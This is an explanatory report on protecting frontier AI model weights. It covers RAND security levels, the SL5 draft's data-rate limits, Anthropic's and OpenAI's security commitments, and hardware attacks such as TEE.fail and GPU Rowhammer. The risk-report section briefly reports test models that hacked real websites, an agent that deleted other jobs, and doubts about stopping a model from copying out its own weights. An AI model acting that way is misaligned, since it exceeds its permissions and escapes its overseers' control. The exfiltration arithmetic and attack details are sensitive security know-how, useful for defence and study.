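If the guards, the vetting and the software all fail, the last defence is the size of the weights, because large files take a long time to copy out over a slow connection. The catalogue's control SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration (the removal of data from a system) and to test whether they have. The SL5 draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave a "Weight Enclave", the most isolated part of the network, where the protected models run.

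A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one million bits a second, copying the weights takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The same connection can carry about 20,000 words of text a second, so people could still get answers from the model. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, which makes it unusually robust against a bribed employee or an unknown software flaw.

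Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the limit, because it depends on the model and the attacker. One million bits a second may be too high. At that rate, a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, and extract them in about 46 days. But a company with thousands of copies of a model doing research might find even 20,000 words a second restrictive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only plans for experiments and letting less capable models carry them out.

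The limit is hardest on developers who train one model across several sites. The machines have to exchange large amounts of data during training, and people would have to carry anything over the limit between buildings on encrypted drives. The authors concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule, and they mention one delivery of updates a day as a speculative alternative.

Ordinary traffic between SL5 buildings can use a network connection, to which the draft applies SC-29, the catalogue's control on diversity of technology. A company must put at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection, with the second encrypting the output of the first. A spy who knows of a flaw in one supplier's device, or planted it, still has to break the other supplier's encryption. The National Security Agency follows the same "Rule of Two".

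NIST warns that mixing technologies adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. More seriously, the authors do not know whether any number of these devices can protect a long-distance connection from a leading state.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

Limiting a connection's speed does not protect small secrets. A ten-page memo could explain how to train a better model, and it would get through the same connection in about a quarter of a second. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to such know-how, which covers methods for designing, training and running models.

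Between 2012 and 2023, better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so developers could get nearly three times as much from the same chips each year. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds. But the thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, so stolen methods are more useful to a rival developer than to a criminal gang.

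A company can keep its weights on a few closely watched servers, but its know-how is spread across code, slides, chat messages and the heads of its researchers, many of whom need it to do their jobs. Some of the best ideas are also short. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

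Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of which are new. They include coaxing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and learning from former employees. Even amateurs could use several of the vectors, usually because of a company mistake, such as leaving a password exposed. The 20 experts who took part worried most about people, including those who give away secrets unintentionally.

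Another proposed set of five levels adds to the protections for weights. Its main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third introduces formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and bans personal devices from AI research. At the fourth, staff have to follow strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships, and the company plants false information to trace leaks. The fifth forbids remote work and includes living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

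### Expert guesses, checklists and slower research

All these levels rely heavily on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's scores are rough summaries of the experts' views, not calculated averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors.

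RAND argues that relying on published evidence alone would be worse. Several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting only public cases would make these attackers look weaker than they are. RAND also overruled experts whose claims contradicted documented attacks. The secrecy of state attacks is a good reason to consult people who know about them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores for the attackers that matter most.

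At least one of the 2024 estimates, the one for distillation, now looks too low. The experts scored it 2 for industrial spies and standard state operations, and 3 for the strongest states. If the American agencies' accusations are right, Chinese companies were using distillation on a large scale by the end of that year. RAND did mark it as an attack that could change very rapidly.

A company might also complete the checklist without being secure. It could apply every SL3 measure to its main servers but forget a copy of the weights on a less protected machine. RAND warns that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wants security teams to use them as a starting point and then test their defenses. At SL3, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in. At SL4, the company also tries to steal its own weights. Such tests can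 find gaps that a checklist would miss, but if a company runs them in private, the public has to rely on its account of the results.

The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. For its Red Zones, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The draft also lets each company set important values, such as the speed limit on outgoing data. Developers also contributed to the draft. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although the authors say that this does not imply endorsement. Their involvement probably makes the requirements more practical, but it is also a reason for someone else to judge whether a developer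 has met them.

Developers are most likely to act on the objection that these security measures would hinder research. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The SL5 draft goes further and bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers must have even small code changes tested and signed before trying them there.

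Thiergart and colleagues reply that researchers can still experiment quickly on the rest of the SL5 network, where untested code may run in confined environments. That helps with work that does not involve the weights directly, but training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings all involve them, and these make up a large part of a frontier developer's work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate over protecting know-how mostly agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company. The SL5 Task Force would let developers put off part of the decision by paying for the buildings, chips and vetting now and accepting slower research only once a model seemed to need the protection. A developer in a close race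 would then have to slow its research when its lead was most valuable.

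## How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees. If so, neither company can reliably protect its model weights from hackers working for a capable government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said it could not verify the report.

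Brianna Rosen used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked closely at how both companies protect themselves. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". To improve, she said, they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the companies' research. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

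The story came two days after the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A foreign government that stole those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data, including encrypted data it may already have collected.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies. The hiring suggests that OpenAI takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how well the company protects its weights now.

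### What RAND could judge from outside

Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. RAND could still have learned a good deal by reading the company's policies, interviewing former employees, looking for exposed machines on the internet and studying past incidents.

Public evidence is more useful for ruling out a high rating than for confirming a lower one. If a company admits that it cannot stop new kinds of attack by states, a reviewer can conclude without access to its systems that it is below SL4. But RAND's test for SL3 is an attempted break-in by an elite team that has seen the system's design and code, and nobody can run that test from outside. A reviewer without access might rate a company too low by missing a defence it keeps secret, or too high by missing an unprotected copy of the weights.

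Anthropic's objection is therefore strongest on the narrow question of whether the company is at SL3 or just below. It does little to answer the more serious charge about states, because Anthropic had already conceded it in August.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, goes through the report's appendix on model weights. Anthropic aims to protect its weights from cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders or from state hackers who combine several "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It says no frontier developer, itself included, can protect against those stronger attackers, though it presumably judged the other developers without access to their systems.

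Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders supports Rosen's "not even fully", because a company that can stop only less sophisticated insiders falls somewhat short of SL3. How far short depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated".

Several of the ten controls in the appendix would hinder the attack described earlier, in which someone takes over an administrator's cloud account and decrypts the weights. The attacker would need a physical security key as well as a password. Anthropic requires users of powerful cloud accounts to sign in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. Its systems block sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, and a second person must approve access to the weights. Other controls allow only approved software to run, restrict where cloud storage can be located, and limit how fast data can leave.

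Anthropic redacted the caveats to six of the ten controls, and readers cannot tell which six. A caveat might be trivial, or it might mean that a control is missing from an entire data centre.

The incidents in the risk report are more informative than the list. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to the restricted model Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of discovering the access, and they never reached the weights. In another case, an employee set AI agents to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources while Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. One agent deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

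In a third failure, models in an Anthropic test had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The test environment is not where Anthropic guards its weights, but a company that overlooks so many open connections may also miss a slow leak of its weights. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out.

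The risk report gives two reasons to care about theft. First, Fable 5, which anyone can buy, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. They differ in the filters around them, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Second, Anthropic has a stronger model that it calls Model 2. Employees use it "heavily" for coding and other work, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Theft is therefore a rival's main way to get it.

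Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others. Attackers are improving faster than defences, partly because of AI. And as Anthropic makes distillation and fake accounts more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's commitments on weights are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it first published in September 2023. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. One set of safeguards was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own standard, which differs from RAND's similarly named SL3.

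In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company would plant fake model weights to catch intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices and hire outside experts to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee under the control of a foreign intelligence service. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic said it applied the protections as a precaution, before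 it had established that the model needed them.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that ASL-3 was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

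The first part of the argument is reasonable, since anyone can attempt a jailbreak from home. The second is weaker, because a single employee could post the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and large numbers of people would then have an unguarded model after all. The timing was also unfortunate, even if Anthropic had good reasons, because it relaxed the standard about a week before first having to meet it.

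Anthropic's security commitments still cover corporate spies. A critical online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that these must include any spies working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models on machines that belong to Google and Amazon, whose employees have physical access to them. This matters even if none of these companies is planning a theft, because Anthropic promised protection against a capability that its suppliers plainly have.

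The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the industry, it recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any model that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

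Its reason is that a careful developer who stops to build defences may fall behind careless ones, leaving the world no safer. This argument applies better to pausing research than to protecting weights. If Anthropic protects its best model from a foreign state, that state lacks the model whether or not other developers protect theirs, though it could still steal a similar one from another developer. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

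### Anthropic's targets for 2027

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, sets dates for some improvements but calls them goals that may change. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This would help protect against the insiders whom ASL-3 doesn't cover. By July 1, it wants to finish "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models that most need SL4 could arrive before the July target.

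The roadmap also describes a trial of much stricter security. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that networks isolated from the internet would be feasible within one or two years, and it delayed the first phase of the trial from May to September to focus on more immediate improvements. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, but it has not disclosed the result. It put little effort into the corresponding physical security, which the SL5 draft puts first. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

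### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's main commitments are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires a "High" standard of security for models with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The standard includes layered defences, access limited to what each job needs, checks on outside software, continuous monitoring and independent audits. For "Critical" capabilities, that version requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. By August 2026, Axios had reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

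OpenAI's 2025 framework names no RAND security level, so a reader cannot tell from it which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Google DeepMind addressed these recommendations to the industry as a whole and said they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

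All three companies therefore allowed themselves to offer less than the strongest protection described in their own documents if competitors did the same. OpenAI's framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

Most security controls are hard for an outsider to evaluate, but an outsider can estimate how much the limit on outgoing data in Anthropic's list would slow theft by dividing the size of the weights by the transfer rate, as in the SL5 draft. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second and about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second.

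The longer figure assumes that the file can leave through only one connection. If a hundred machines hold copies of the model and each can send one megabit a second, a thief who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 22 hours. To prevent this, the limit has to cover the whole site, or the thief must be unable to combine the machines' allowances. Compressing the file also reduces the time needed, as it would under the SL5 draft.

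A public chatbot cannot work with a total limit of one megabit. If a million people are using it and each receives 200 characters a second, the answers alone come to about 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic would have the whole model in under six days. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its service's outputs came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the prototype is meant to protect the integrity of the answers, but it could also make it harder to smuggle out other data in their place.

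A developer opening a new data centre needs to move its weights there quickly and will not wait 93 days. It must have a faster route, such as a network connection or a case of encrypted drives, and a thief will look for it. If the limit is a software setting, someone with a stolen administrator account may also be able to raise it, which is why RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4.

Even a bandwidth limit that works perfectly only delays theft. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. At one megabit a second, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model six times in that period. A slow theft is still less valuable than a fast one, since the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it, but stopping the theft altogether requires someone to watch the connection.

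### Does publishing a weakness help attackers?

Anthropic withholds parts of its risk reports and roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and for some details this is clearly right. Publishing which six controls had caveats, and what the caveats were, would give that information to anyone planning a theft. The level of outgoing traffic that sets off an alarm should also stay secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

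A hardware speed limit of one megabit a second slows a thief equally whether or not the thief knows about it. If a developer published the limit and the model's approximate size, outsiders could work out the minimum time needed to copy the weights. Publishing both figures would also give a thief some help with planning, and rivals might learn something from the size, so a developer could reasonably publish only the minimum copying time in days.

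Admitting that sophisticated state hackers are out of scope probably reveals even less to attackers, because a capable intelligence agency can test a company's defences itself and silence would not deter it. The admission is useful to customers and officials, though. A government deciding whether to share secrets with Anthropic knows not to assume that they are safe from another government. The admission is also easier to believe than a boast because it makes the company look worse, although the claim that "no other developer does better" limits the damage.

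Independent reviewers could check the redacted parts without publishing them. Anthropic's current policy requires such a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at any time, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report. At least 200 employees can see the unredacted version, and Anthropic says they are free to raise concerns, but they would be judging their own employer's security.

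Anthropic's candour also exposed it to criticism. In December, Faisal and Mehta both used its August admission to support the unfavourable rating, and neither quoted a comparable statement from OpenAI, which received the same rating. Because critics can quote the weaknesses a developer publishes, each company has a reason to publish less unless all of them have to disclose the same things.

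## Attacks on AI chips: TEE.fail and GPU Rowhammer

RAND expects a developer at SL4 to use confidential computing, and private AI services such as Cohere's depend on it. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can forge the attestation reports that give people reason to trust confidential computing. Other researchers have taken over entire computers just by running a program on an Nvidia graphics card. So far, nobody has publicly demonstrated such a takeover on the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models.

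### How confidential computing works on a GPU

An Nvidia GPU cannot provide confidential computing by itself. It needs an Intel or AMD server processor to create the TEE, in this case a confidential virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia added support for confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

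Nvidia publishes only an outline of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between the H100 and its software. When the system starts, the GPU and Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

The connection between the processor and the GPU runs through hardware that the operator controls. To send a prompt to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and writes it to a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU reads it, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The answer returns the same way. A firewall stops the operator's software from reading the protected region directly.

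Before sending any secrets, the customer needs two attestation reports. The processor signs one about the virtual machine. The GPU signs the other with a key derived partly from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory. The GPU's report contains 64 digital fingerprints of components such as firmware. Software in the virtual machine compares these fingerprints with Nvidia's published list and checks with Nvidia that none of the GPU's certificates have been revoked.

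According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed. The developer can then release the separate key to the model's weights.

### What the H100 leaves exposed, and what protection costs

Prompts and weights are unencrypted in the H100's memory, so Nvidia relies on the firewall to block software and on the chip's construction to block physical probes. The memory is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package would risk destroying the chip.

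They also found that the H100 encrypts the contents of the driver's commands but not most of the information sent with them. An operator could therefore see when the virtual machine issues commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The operator can also infer the size of large transfers from how long they take. These leaks reveal more about how the machine is working than about what a customer typed.

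The firewall hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses from the operator's side, 1,042 returned a value. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 matter. Gu and colleagues also could not judge the security of Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software, which carries much of the traffic.

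Their H100 system supported confidential computing on only one GPU at a time, which is too few for the largest models. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, can also encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured the protection's effect on performance by running the same work with it on and off on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

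Well-configured inference was about 1% to 3% slower with protection, but unmodified software could lose 30% to 40% of its speed. In one unmodified set-up with a single GPU, protection reduced speed by 35% to 39% because the software had to wait for each token to come back from the GPU before scheduling the next step. The encrypted command channel can also add delay. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated model that sent about 181 commands for each step of its answer, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%.

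Training was 10% to 13% slower, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. For inference, speed is now a weak reason to refuse customers this protection. But Asad and Grunseid measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection worked.

### How TEE.fail gets secrets out of encrypted memory

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that trusted execution environments could fail against someone with physical access to the server. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. Their set-up used second-hand equipment and cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work.

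The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption, which computes the ciphertext (the scrambled data) only from the key, the memory address and the original data. If the same data is written to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is identical, so an attacker who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats at that address.

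Suppose a hospital's program writes each patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", to the same place in memory. The watcher sees only two different ciphertexts. If they know one patient's result, they can work out all the others. Stronger encryption would mix in a number that changes with every write, so two "positive" results would look unrelated.

Attestation keys leak in a similar way. To sign a report, the processor does a long calculation with a secret number, repeatedly using the number's next few digits to choose a value from a small table. Someone who can recognise the table's entries by their ciphertexts can therefore recover the number a few digits at a time, and then work out the signing key from it. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to recover the key.

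The TEE.fail researchers took a key from a fully updated Intel processor that Intel's system rated as trusted. This key certifies the other keys that sign the processor's attestation reports, so the researchers could use it to produce valid reports for any computer, including one with no protection at all. They told The Hacker News (2025), "we can pretend that your data and code is running inside a CVM," or confidential virtual machine.

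Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD Zen 5 processors, both of which use DDR5, the current type of server memory. Intel's official statement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory.

On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but the feature does not stop a device attached to the memory wires from reading it.

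The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The company that runs the server has that control, but an intruder who briefly got into the data centre probably would not. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. However, a forged report carries a valid signature, so a victim would have little reason to suspect it.

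### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

Chuang and colleagues defeated the GPU's protection without breaking the GPU itself. The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running in confidential mode, but not which virtual machine it is attached to. Normally the customer relies on the software in the virtual machine to request the report from its own GPU, and on the processor's report to show that nobody has altered that software.

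An operator who can forge the processor's report can replace the software, then obtain a real report from a GPU in another computer and pass it off as their own. TEE.fail demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TEEs. One of them, a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection, so the operator could have read every prompt.

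Customers can now check both reports in one step with an Intel service that, according to Intel (2026), supports the H100 and B200. This is more convenient, but it is not enough to catch a processor report signed with a stolen key.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position, and points out in *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) that it had described the limits of this encryption in a 2021 technical paper. Both companies had therefore disclosed the weakness in principle, though few chatbot users would have read the documents.

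There is also no easy fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Its older encryption for personal computers varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, far too little for a large language model. Intel switched to deterministic encryption when it raised the limit to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for reducing the risk of physical attacks, says that Intel dropped the older design partly for performance, and that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

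For many customers, the vendors' position is reasonable. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider may mainly fear hackers and the provider's other customers, none of whom can reach the memory slots. Confidential computing still helps against someone who steals an administrator's password, since the password doesn't give them physical access to the server.

It is much less reasonable for a customer whose adversary is the operator, because the operator owns the building, employs the guards and can open the server at any time. Intel advises customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", but this customer has to rely on the operator's description of those properties. A government that can compel the operator to cooperate presents the same problem.

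Sellers of confidential computing do not always make this limit clear. In June 2026, eight months after TEE.fail, Asad and Grunseid listed "someone with physical access" among those who could read an unprotected prompt, and wrote that confidential computing "closes this gap". AMD and Intel say it does not protect against an attacker who attaches a device to the memory.

TEE.fail can also hurt customers who trust their operator, because a valid attestation report doesn't by itself show that the machine is in that operator's data centre. Suppose a hospital trusts a large cloud provider's guards. A criminal could take a key from a server in a garage, use it to sign reports for an unprotected computer, and try to have the hospital's data sent there.

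Customers can prevent this by accepting only particular machines. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* would have organisations vouch for specific machines. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are already adopting such checks.

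None of these checks can stop the operator of an approved data centre from tampering with its own servers. The customer still has to trust the operator, though less than with an ordinary server, where one administrator can read a prompt with a few commands, perhaps from home. To read it under confidential computing, somebody has to go to the rack and attach a device, which cameras may record and an auditor might find.

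The vendors also cannot dismiss every recent attack as physical. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Because AMD derives a separate key for each firmware version, an operator with that secret could pass off a machine with insecure firmware as fully updated.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

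Rowhammer is another attack that needs no physical access. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it regularly, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many graphics cards. A program that repeatedly accesses one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. A cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes value, so a 1 may become a 0.

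The program needs no permission to read or change the neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Memory makers have added defences that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers have found ways to hide their activity among accesses to other rows.

In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto became the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on an Nvidia GPU, with an attack called GPUHammer. They flipped bits in the weights of AI models on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but a single flip can do a lot of damage.

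Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called BF16, which uses eight of the bits for an exponent that sets the number's size. Flipping the highest of those eight bits turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that changes to the last seven of the 16 bits matter least.

### From a damaged model to control of the computer

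Flipped bits can spoil a model's answers. In April 2026, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can also give a program access to all of a GPU's memory. Each program on a GPU has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into real locations in memory and so determine what it can reach. The researchers flipped a bit in their own program's page table so that it pointed to another page table, which let the program edit its own translations.

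They used this access to steal secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and to leak a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a library that many AI programs use for arithmetic, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. An operator who checked the model's weights for damage would have found none.

The team then used the GPU to take over the whole computer. Many servers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach got past it by altering data that Nvidia's driver trusted and exploiting flaws in the driver. This gave the team a "root shell", meaning full control of the operating system. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack can start from a program with no special privileges, so it threatens a machine with several users even if only one of them uses the GPU at a time.

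Two other groups published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which took over the host computer only when the IOMMU was turned off. In August, the Toronto laboratory followed with a stronger attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the four earlier attacks. All five worked on the RTX A6000.

| Attack | Made public | Bit flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Works with error correction on |
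|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | Less accurate AI models | No |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | Yes |

GPUThor produced about 150 times as many bit flips on the A6000 as GDDRHammer, without any change to the card. The low counts in the earlier papers were due to the limits of those attacks rather than the strength of the memory.

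### Nvidia's advice and how it failed

After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended turning on error correction. The card then stores check bits with its data, probably one byte for every 16. These let it repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. If three bits in a group flip, the card may "repair" the data to a wrong value without detecting the error.

Error correction stopped the first four attacks for customers who followed the advice to turn it on, but it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud services that rented out vulnerable cards with error correction off by default. The provider that rented cards to the GPUThor team gave customers no way to turn it on.

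GPUThor also got past error correction. Tests on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, produced 387 double flips and two triple flips. On an A6000 with error correction enabled, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each of these errors shuts down the GPU until someone resets it, and the researchers estimated that a cloud machine under continuous attack would be out of service 22.7% of the time.

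The researchers also took over the host computer with error correction on. They spent about four days finding suitable bits, and the attack then gained full access to the GPU's memory in less than two minutes. Flipping three bits worked even with the IOMMU on. Flipping two bits made the card shut down after about ten milliseconds, which was long enough to take over a computer with the IOMMU off.

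Nvidia had known about GPUThor since April 29, 2026, and asked the researchers not to publish until August 25. It issued a security notice on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also received advance warning. After the earlier GPUBreach disclosure, Google had paid the researchers a $600 reward, and Nvidia had said only that it might update its existing notice.

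Nvidia now recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, monitoring cards for memory errors, and using data-centre products where security matters more, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. OSG warned its members that error correction was not a complete defence and that a driver update alone would not fully fix the problem.

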